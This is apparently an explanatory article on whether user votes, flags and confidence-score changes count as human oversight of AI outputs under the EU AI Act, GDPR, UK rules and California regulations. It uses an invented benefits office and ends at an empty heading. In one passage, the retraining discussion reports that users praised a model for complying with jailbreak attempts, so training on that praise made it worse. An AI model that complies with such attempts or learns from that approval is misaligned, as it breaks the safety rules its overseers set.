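# Does user feedback count as human oversight of AI outputs?

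## What are user feedback and human oversight?

User feedback is a signal that a person gives about an AI system's output, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer or a written note that the answer cites a repealed rule. Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system by people who can understand its outputs and override, reverse or stop them. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. An organisation that already collects user votes on its AI outputs has an interest in presenting those votes as oversight.

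User feedback and human oversight both involve a person reacting to an output. Feedback has no effect until a person or software acts on it, whereas an overseer has the power to act and is accountable for using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That person needs proper training and enough authority to override the system. The document disclaims any legal interpretation, but the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also refers to people who can disregard, override or reverse an output.

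### The benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model, software that writes text, to answer caseworkers' questions about eligibility rules. The office stores each answer and reuses it when another caseworker asks the same question. The software gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Caseworkers can vote answers up or down, which changes their scores. The software ranks answers by score and hides any that fall below 0.4.

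One stored answer gives the monthly income limit for a single applicant as €1,200, but the rules set it at €1,400. A caseworker who relies on this answer will wrongly turn away an applicant who earns €1,300. Caseworkers see the answer because it entered the store above the threshold.

The office is invented, but this kind of error is realistic. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, draws only on official guidance, and its developers have raised its accuracy score from 76 to 90 percent, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). At that level of accuracy, it could still quite easily give a wrong figure.

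One existing store with confidence scores is cq, run by the company Mozilla.ai. It holds notes that AI coding agents (programs that carry out programming tasks largely on their own) write for one another. According to the *Quickstart* page of the cq documentation, a new note starts at a confidence of 0.5, and the number rises as other agents confirm it. Agents can also flag a note as wrong or stale, according to the *Introduction* page. Most of the voters in cq are therefore machines, and people come in later, to approve notes before other agents can use them from the shared store. In the benefits office the voters are human, so it is more tempting to claim human oversight there.

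### What a signal contains

Feedback comes in several forms, and they carry very different amounts of information.

| Form | In the benefits office | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A caseworker clicks thumbs-down | Disapproval, without a reason |
| Star rating | She gives two stars out of five | A degree of dissatisfaction, without a reason |
| Flag | She marks the answer "out of date" | A suspected problem and perhaps its type |
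| Written correction | She types "the limit is €1,400" | The error and a proposed repair |
| Accept or reject | She uses the answer in a letter, or discards it | Her willingness to rely on it |
| Change of confidence score | She lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3 | Her own estimate of its reliability |

A thumbs-down on the income-limit answer might mean that the figure is wrong, that the text is too long, or that the caseworker disliked having to refuse somebody. Ratings don't reliably show accuracy either, because they record satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with a false answer. The GOV.UK Chat team measured the two separately. In a survey, 73 percent of users found the assistant useful and 64 percent were satisfied, while the 90 percent accuracy score came from subject experts and automated tools.

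More detailed feedback can help a model correct errors that it would not fix on its own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in good answers and then write three versions of a user's reaction: one only called the answer wrong, one named the problem, and one explained how to fix it. The researchers then asked two models to improve the faulty answers. The smaller model repaired 42.7 percent of them without feedback and 77.9 percent with it. The larger model, which had also planted the errors, repaired 86.3 percent without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. But the simulated users always knew where the error was, because the model that planted it also wrote their comments, whereas a busy caseworker would have to find the error herself.

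People also give feedback in the messages they type. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversation logs in which users rephrased a request, pointed out an error with or without correcting it, or asked for something the answer had left out. In long conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained such feedback.

Much user feedback concerns the user's own wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then adds that it should be vegan, which is no evidence that the recipe was bad. They had a model classify real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model classified only 47.9 percent as applying to everyone. A benefits office would face the same difficulty whenever a caseworker votes down a correct general rule because it does not fit an unusual client.

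### From click to consequence

The model writes the income-limit answer in reply to a question, and the answer appears on a caseworker's screen. The software stores the text with a score. Some days later, a colleague asks the same question, gets the stored answer and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The software combines this click with earlier ones, for example by averaging them. What happens next depends on how the provider and the office have set up the system, and users can tell little about it from the button.

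Sometimes user feedback is only recorded. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* describes how Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building chatbots, counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and charts them for the team in charge of the chatbot. It does the same with satisfaction scores out of five from end-of-session surveys, and it keeps the feedback with the conversation transcripts. Someone may repair the chatbot after seeing the charts, but until then the next person can get the same wrong answer.

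In the benefits office, a vote changes an answer's score and therefore its rank, and enough downvotes hide the answer. Both effects are automatic. The software applies a threshold that somebody chose in advance, and nobody at the office has decided that the answer is false. If the answer is only ranked lower, anyone who scrolls down can still see the wrong figure. Hiding it protects later applicants but does not provide the right figure or notify the person on €1,300.

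Software can also hide an answer for reasons unrelated to error. According to the *Architecture* page, cq drops a note from its store if no agent has looked it up or confirmed it for a set period. It instead attaches a warning to a disputed note when an agent retrieves it.

A signal can instead put the output in a queue for human review. Genie, a tool in Azure Databricks, answers employees' questions about their company's data and asks under each answer whether it is correct. The user can click "Yes", "Fix it" to name the problem and have Genie try again, or "Request review" to send the exchange to people with permission to manage the tool, who can confirm or correct the answer. Microsoft's *Test and monitor a Genie Space* tells these managers that Genie's behaviour "does not change based on user feedback alone", so the power to act on the user's signal lies with them.

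Retraining has the widest effect because it alters the model itself, so it can change answers to questions nobody voted on. In the simplest version, developers train the model towards responses that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues found that this can make a model worse. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and users were pleased because the model had complied.

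### Who votes and who decides

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

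The Act's definitions do not include "user", which here means the caseworker who reads the answers and works with them. The overseer is the person the deployer has assigned to oversight. Deployers of high-risk systems must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority and must support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. In the benefits office, the overseer could be a senior specialist who can withdraw any stored answer. The EDPS calls such a person an "operator", but the AI Act uses that word for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The affected person is the applicant, who may never learn that an AI system was involved.

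A vote can come from a user, such as the caseworker during her work, or from an overseer, such as the specialist checking the store. It can also come from an affected person, such as the applicant, if the office publishes its answers online with a "Was this helpful?" button. The EDPS wants organisations to gather feedback from affected people through forms, appeals and anonymous error reports, which it calls "an essential input for human operators". By that description, the applicant's feedback informs oversight, but the overseer still decides.

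A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can also give a person authority over an AI's output. Citizens Advice, a network of local organisations in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt and other problems, has tested an AI assistant named Caddy. An adviser puts a client's question to Caddy, which drafts an answer. According to the developers' page *Introducing Caddy*, the draft goes to a supervisor before the adviser can see it. The supervisor can edit the draft, then clicks thumbs-up to approve it or thumbs-down to reject it. In a pilot, supervisors approved 80 percent of the answers, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*.

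Timing matters as much as rank. The Caddy supervisor clicks before the client hears anything. The EDPS regards this period as critical because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. In the benefits office, the vote may come after the applicant has gone home.

This authority can also weaken over time. Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was exploring that option for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. If a wrong income limit got into such a bank, advisers could give it to clients without a supervisor checking it.

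### Automation bias

People who vote on AI outputs and people who oversee them are both prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions and discount information that contradicts them. Giving people authority does not remove this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people overlooking cues that would reveal an error, assuming that the system knows better than they do, and preferring mental shortcuts. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

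Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes this distinction from research on people, then tests whether language models over-rely on software tools in a similar way. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she reads €1,200 on her screen and refuses the applicant. She would make an error of omission if the software highlighted doubtful answers in yellow and she never opened the regulations because the income-limit answer had a high score and no highlight.

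The EDPS concludes that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Similarly, an upvote from a caseworker who trusted an answer without checking it adds no evidence that the answer is right, but it still raises the score that her colleagues see.

### The legal question and the empirical question

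Whether user feedback counts as human oversight is partly a legal question. Votes, flags and changes to a confidence score must meet the definitions in law and official guidance, and whether they do depends on who gives the feedback, what authority they have and what they can do to the output. There is also an empirical question of whether feedback corrects errors or reinforces them, which depends on how often voters notice a wrong answer and what the software does with their votes.

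A system can meet a legal requirement for human oversight and still leave errors uncorrected. The documentation for cq describes the system as "EU AI Act compliant by design" because it records who approved each note and when. Such a record helps to establish responsibility, but it doesn't prevent a reviewer from approving a false note. Formal authority to override a system may also go unused. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. The EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and too little training to do so effectively, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

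Conversely, votes can get a wrong answer hidden even when nobody is responsible for oversight. Suppose the benefits office has assigned oversight to nobody, but most of its caseworkers know the income limit by heart. They vote the wrong answer down, its score drops below 0.4 within a week, and the software hides it.

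## What do the rules require of human oversight?

The caseworkers who downvote an answer with the wrong income limit may protect the next applicant, but a regulator would look at who was responsible for checking the answer and what power they had. The relevant rules are the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of the GDPR, and California's privacy regulations.

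The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the duty between providers and deployers. The other three apply their rules on automated decisions only when no person takes a real part in the decision. Those rules restrict the organisation or give the affected person extra rights. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe superficial human involvement as real, and much of the official guidance is meant to stop them from doing so.

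### The EU AI Act

Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under the text published by the European Commission, providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

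Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's outputs correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
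5. intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

The list includes both knowledge and the power to act on it. If a specialist at the benefits office can delete any stored answer but has never learned which questions the model tends to get wrong, she can override answers without knowing when she should.

Paragraph 4 of Article 14 does not require anyone to review every output. The article requires a check on each result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

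Under Article 26, the people a deployer assigns to oversee the system must have competence, training, authority and support. Authority alone was not enough in Poland's employment services. The deployer can decide how to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. According to the European Commission's page on the article, the deployer must also monitor the system, generally keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive fields to make or help make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

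These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in which the European Parliament and Council postponed them. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The five capabilities in Article 14 have not changed. The Act's transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's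 *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Even after those dates, the oversight duty will not apply to most AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

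In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Under the draft, as Cuatrecasas explain, a system can be high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. An employer could not avoid the high-risk classification of a CV-ranking tool by having a recruiter approve the ranking. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a disclaimer against high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples encourage them. For example, a company that sells a general chatbot might not be able to rely on terms that forbid its use in hiring if its advertisement shows a manager using it to compare applicants.

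The benefits office is a borderline case. Its software would belong to the essential-services area if it assesses whether a particular applicant qualifies, but might not if it only provides caseworkers with information about the regulations. Much would then depend on how the provider describes and sells it.

### The GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human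 intervention afterwards.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. Oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

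*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags as an underperformer for clocking in late. A human assessor might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another example, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, and a person recognises a misplaced comma. In both cases, the assessor knows or can find out something that the algorithm did not take into account. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether other information is relevant.

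The document acknowledges that human assessors have biases and that some variables are better left to software. Assessors may also defer to a score even when their own judgment is sound. In the authority's example, an interviewer concludes that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has scored the applicant's cover letter at 9. The interviewer may start to doubt their own impression because they cannot explain it as neatly as the software presents a score.

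The Dutch Data Protection Authority released its final guidance in July 2025, covering people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring through figures such as the override rate, which is how often assessors depart from the algorithm. A rate of 1 percent could mean that the algorithm is nearly always right or that assessors approve whatever they see. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) acknowledges that the guidance leaves open when the outcome of a process is a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly.

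The EU's Court of Justice has also looked beyond formal authority. Its SCHUFA ruling concerned credit scores that a German company produces and lenders use to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, there is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the loan decision rests decisively on the score, even if the person responsible has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's provisions on automation bias and on the choice of overseers and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR. This seems right, because the AI Act's duties concern how people design a system and organise its use, whereas the court examined what determined the outcome.

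Automated processing can also play a large part in a case without breaching Article 22. A ministerial answer published by the Dutch lower house, Tweede Kamer (2025), describes the Dutch authority's advice on software that selects cases for the tax, benefits and customs services. Under that advice, no specific legal basis is necessary if officials use the selection only to judge whether they need to make enquiries or collect information, if any consequences for the person come only after meaningful human handling, and if further conditions are met.

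### The UK

The UK has moved away from the EU's model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Organisations can now make significant decisions by machine more freely, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

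The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article did not define the term. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects, while the general regime also covers favourable ones.

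The statute does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), fills this in ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
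- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says these criteria are not exhaustive and expects the person to apply them to every decision the organisation makes about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the benefits office automated its refusals and a manager sampled five in every hundred, the other ninety-five would still be solely automated.

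Human involvement has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software profiles customers and sets their credit limits, with an employee looking at a case only if the customer challenges the result. These decisions lack meaningful human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finish their work long before any particular decision. Entering the data does not count either.

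The guidance also gives an example of sufficient involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late on a set number of occasions. The human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The software supplied the facts, but the manager made the decision. The ICO adds that organisations should record how the person was involved.

The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising published on 13 November 2026, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final criteria could therefore differ from the draft, although the statutory definition already binds organisations.

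Many organisations may misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. With only 30 employers, this is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

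### California

California's rules apply to businesses that use automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions about consumers. The state's privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025, and businesses already using the technology this way must comply by 1 January 2027. The law firm Faegre Drinker sets out the wording in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). Section 7001(e) covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

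Human involvement has three parts, and the reviewer must satisfy all of them:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Unless its reviewers meet the definition of human involvement, a business must carry out a risk assessment, notify consumers before using the technology, let them opt out, and give them access to information about how it reached the decision. The definition therefore matters a great deal to businesses, and people criticized it from both sides during the consultation.

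Some critics thought the definition too weak. An earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, and they objected that the narrower wording would let a business get by with minimal human participation. They pointed to automation bias and asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency answered that the definition is "a clear performance-based standard". Reviewers must analyse the output, which in the agency's view already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

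Other commenters thought the test too demanding. They argued that a reviewer could not examine all relevant information, and proposed requiring reviewers to have the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate, without requiring them to review each result. The agency declined to change the text but confirmed that reviewers need not examine "all" information.

The agency's answer about review time is useful because it rules out a reviewer who approves a case every few seconds. It does less to address the concern about automation bias, since a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a case, read everything, and still defer to the software. The agency also pointed to laws against discrimination, but those do not help an applicant who loses a loan because of an error unrelated to a protected characteristic.

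### The four definitions compared

| | EU AI Act | GDPR | UK GDPR (with draft guidance) | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Overseers whom the deployer appoints | A reviewer with authority and competence | A trained and qualified person | A human reviewer |
| What they must know | The system's abilities and limits, how to read its outputs, the risk of automation bias | All data relevant to the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and the data behind the decision | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information |
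| What they must be able to do | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Change the decision | Influence and alter the decision | Make or change the decision on the basis of their analysis |
| When | While the system is in use | While the decision is being made | Before the organisation applies the decision | While the decision is being made |
| In how many cases | No set number, except for remote biometric identification | Every decision that is to stay outside Article 22 | Every decision that is to count as having human involvement | Every significant decision that is to stay outside the rules |
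| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

All four rules require a person to have the power to change an outcome. They differ most clearly in how many cases a person has to look at. The AI Act covers oversight of a system, while the other three cover individual decisions. An overseer who monitors a system's performance, investigates anomalies and can shut it down might satisfy Article 14 without ever seeing most of its outputs. Under the UK draft, each significant decision that nobody reviewed would still count as solely automated.

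### Systems that fall outside all four

The AI Act's human oversight requirements apply when a system's intended purpose makes it high-risk. The GDPR and the UK rules apply to decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects and in which nobody is meaningfully involved. California's rules apply when a business replaces human decision-making in providing or denying financial services, housing, education, employment or health care.

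Many AI outputs are not decisions about anyone. The ICO's draft describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome that somebody or something reaches after consideration or analysis, and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Applying a simple rule a human has already set is not a decision, for example when a payment system rejects a type of card the shop has chosen not to accept. AI can also just retrieve information, a role the ICO mentions in *What is ADM?* alongside decision support and triage.

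Other outputs are decisions but have little effect. When a video service recommends a film based on someone's viewing history, the ICO regards the choice as solely automated but typically not significant. A system that automatically evaluates whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much to pay, is both solely automated and significant.

Many chatbots and knowledge bases therefore trigger none of the four regimes' oversight rules. A chatbot that suggests recipes makes no significant decision about its user. The notes that coding agents share through cq, the store described earlier, concern software, and an internal archive of repair instructions concerns machines. The operators of such systems can rely entirely on user votes without breaking those rules. The rules can start to apply if an operator puts a system to a new use, for instance if an employer starts asking a general chatbot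 which applicants to reject.

In the benefits office, how the software is used could determine whether a refusal counts as an automated decision. The stored answer about the income limit describes a rule and contains nothing about any applicant. Refusing the person who earns €1,300 is a decision with legal effects. If a caseworker makes it after considering the application properly, it is a human decision, although a mistaken one. If software applied the stored limit to applications and sent out refusals, the office would find it much harder to argue that a person was involved. California's rules would not apply to the office in either case, because they govern businesses and do not list public benefits among significant decisions.

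### Automation bias without a measure

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They criticise Article 14 for requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias without specifying how to do this or what level of bias would be too high. A provider might read the provision as a duty to notify and do no more than add a warning to the manual.

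The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations, but the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider can design the screen and write the instructions. The deployer largely controls workload, training, the working environment and accountability for results, which also affect how much people over-rely on a machine. A well-designed warning from the software company will not help much if the benefits office gives its specialist 400 answers to check in a day.

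Enforcement would be difficult as well. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision rarely proves that automation bias caused it. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and restaging an office's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Often there is also no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example from hiring. A provider states that its system should select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80 percent of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which suggests unfairness by the provider's own measure. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably regard the selection as fair. It would be hard to show that the overseer accepted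 it because of automation bias.

Article 6(3) leaves a further gap by exempting some systems in the sensitive fields from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk. Providers judge this themselves before launch. One exemption covers systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that its maker intended only as support. Once a provider claims the exemption, Article 14 and its mention of automation bias no longer apply.

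Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give the best reply, which comes from Article 14. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and that word would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the measures against automation bias work. On this reading, a provider that only adds a warning to the manual has not done enough and could be fined. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires the "necessary" training and support, and what is necessary depends on the risks that Article 14 names.

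The problem of proof is also less severe than it first appears, because the Act requires technical documentation and record-keeping that experts could use to judge the conditions under which people worked. Timestamps, for example, might show that an overseer approved a long series of outputs seconds apart. That would be fairly good evidence that her checks were not effective, though it would not prove what she was thinking.

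There are also reasons not to write a fixed measure into the law. Research on automation bias is still developing, and the right safeguards differ between a hospital and a bank. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and a rule that penalised only over-reliance might encourage this. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

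These replies make the duty stronger than a warning label, but they depend on an interpretation that regulators and courts have yet to apply, since Article 14 does not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. Even under this interpretation, "effective" oversight has no numerical threshold. The Act requires providers to document how accurate their systems are, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must mark as wrong. It does not specify whether catching three in ten would be enough, or nine in ten.

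## Do votes and confidence adjustments meet these requirements?

A vote by itself does not meet any of the four definitions of human oversight or involvement, because the voter has no duty to check the output and often has no power over what happens to it. But a vote can start a process that meets them if it reaches someone who must investigate the problem and can correct it.

### Four versions of the benefits office

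The benefits office could set up its store of AI-written answers in four ways:

- Logging: the software records votes and does nothing else with them.
- Ranking: votes move an answer up or down the list.
- Hiding: enough downvotes push an answer's score below 0.4, and the software hides it.
- Review: a downvote sends the answer to a specialist whom the office has named as its reviewer. She can withdraw the answer and reopen decisions that caseworkers made by relying on it.

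The table tests each version against the elements that recur in the rules.

| | Logging | Ranking | Hiding | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned person | None | None | None | The specialist |
| Competence | Varies with the voter | Varies with the voter | Varies with the voter | Yes, if the office trains her on the system as well as the rules |
| Access to the relevant facts | The voter may have them, but the log does not | The voter may have them, but the score does not | The voter may have them, but the score does not | Yes, if she can see the regulations and the affected cases |
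| Authority to change the outcome | None | Over the answer's position only | Shared among the voters, over the answer only | Over the answer and past decisions |
| Timing | No effect at any time | Helps later applicants at best | Helps later applicants | Helps later applicants and can repair earlier decisions |
| Coverage of every case | Only answers that attract votes | Only answers that attract votes | Only answers that attract enough downvotes | Only answers that attract a downvote |

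Only the review version has an assigned reviewer. In the others, voting is optional for caseworkers, and a wrong answer can stay in the store for months without anyone neglecting a duty. This is a problem under the AI Act because Article 26 requires the deployer to choose its overseers.

Votes meet the competence requirement better than the others. Caseworkers apply the benefits rules every day and may know the income limit better than their manager does. However, the software gives a new trainee's vote the same weight as a specialist's. Under Article 14, overseers should also understand the system's limitations, such as a tendency to confuse the limit for a single applicant with the limit for a couple. A caseworker can know the regulations thoroughly without knowing that the model makes this mistake.

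A caseworker who votes on an answer while handling an application may have all the relevant facts, but her vote doesn't include them. The software later ranks or hides the answer based on a tally of votes, without anyone considering the regulations or the client's circumstances. The specialist in the review version can consider them, but only if the office has recorded which caseworkers used which answer in which case. Without that record, she could withdraw the €1,200 figure but couldn't find the applicant on €1,300.

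The versions differ most clearly in how much authority they give users. In a guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, treats the power to override an output and the power to stop the system as the requirements that determine the level of human oversight. The logging version provides neither. In the ranking version, a caseworker who is certain that a figure is wrong can make it less prominent but cannot stop a colleague from using it. In the hiding version, she can hide it only if other people agree with her. The specialist can override any answer but may not be able to stop the system. She would need that power if the model started giving wrong income limits in reply to dozens of differently worded questions, because withdrawing the answers one by one would not be enough.

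Votes also tend to come too late. Suppose that on Monday a caseworker refuses the applicant on €1,300, and on Thursday the answer receives the last downvote needed for the software to hide it. The refusal still stands. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, Thursday's vote comes too late to count as involvement in Monday's refusal. The specialist can reopen the decision, which repairs some of the damage, but the applicant may have gone without money in the meantime.

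AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, discusses a case much like the benefits office. Software analyses families' requests for financial aid and proposes an amount, then a public official reviews each request and sets the final amount. The system records both figures. AESIA usually recommends this arrangement for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases. The guide calls the alternative, letting the software act and having a person reverse its mistakes afterwards, "not particularly recommended" for high-risk uses because the harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo. All four versions of the store rely on correcting mistakes afterwards, since caseworkers see an answer before anyone has checked it.

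Finally, votes cover only the answers that people choose to vote on. This gap does not rule out compliance with Article 14, but it is more serious under the rules on individual decisions. Voting is even less systematic than the spot checks that the ICO rejects, because nobody selects which answers are reviewed, and an answer that is wrong but convenient may never get a downvote.

Under the data protection rules, however, the caseworker's own decision on the application matters more than her vote. If software refused applicants automatically, those refusals would still be automated decisions even if she had voted on the stored limit. Her votes would be much like data entry, which the ICO does not count as human involvement.

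### Changing the confidence score directly

Some systems let a user change the confidence score directly. A caseworker who lowers the income-limit answer from 0.8 to 0.3 hides it immediately, without waiting for her colleagues to vote. This is closer to an override than a vote is, because one person can do what otherwise takes a group. It is still a weak override if the next caseworker can raise the score back to 0.8 without giving a reason.

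Raising a score is different because it leaves the output in place and encourages colleagues to rely on it. Approval can be part of oversight, as when Citizens Advice supervisors approve or reject Caddy's drafts. But their job is to examine each draft before an adviser sees it, whereas a caseworker who raises an answer's score from 0.6 to 0.9 because it sounded right hasn't checked the answer.

These adjustments also change what the confidence score means. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists displaying confidence scores among the measures that help users evaluate decisions. But once caseworkers have adjusted a score, it mixes the model's estimate with their own opinions, so a specialist who sees 0.6 cannot tell whether the model gave that score or gave a higher one that two caseworkers lowered.

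Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly, and a score that mixes the model's estimate with the staff's assessment makes that harder. The software could instead show the two separately, with the name of whoever made each change. This would help an overseer interpret the outputs, but someone would still have to oversee the system.

### The Uber decision

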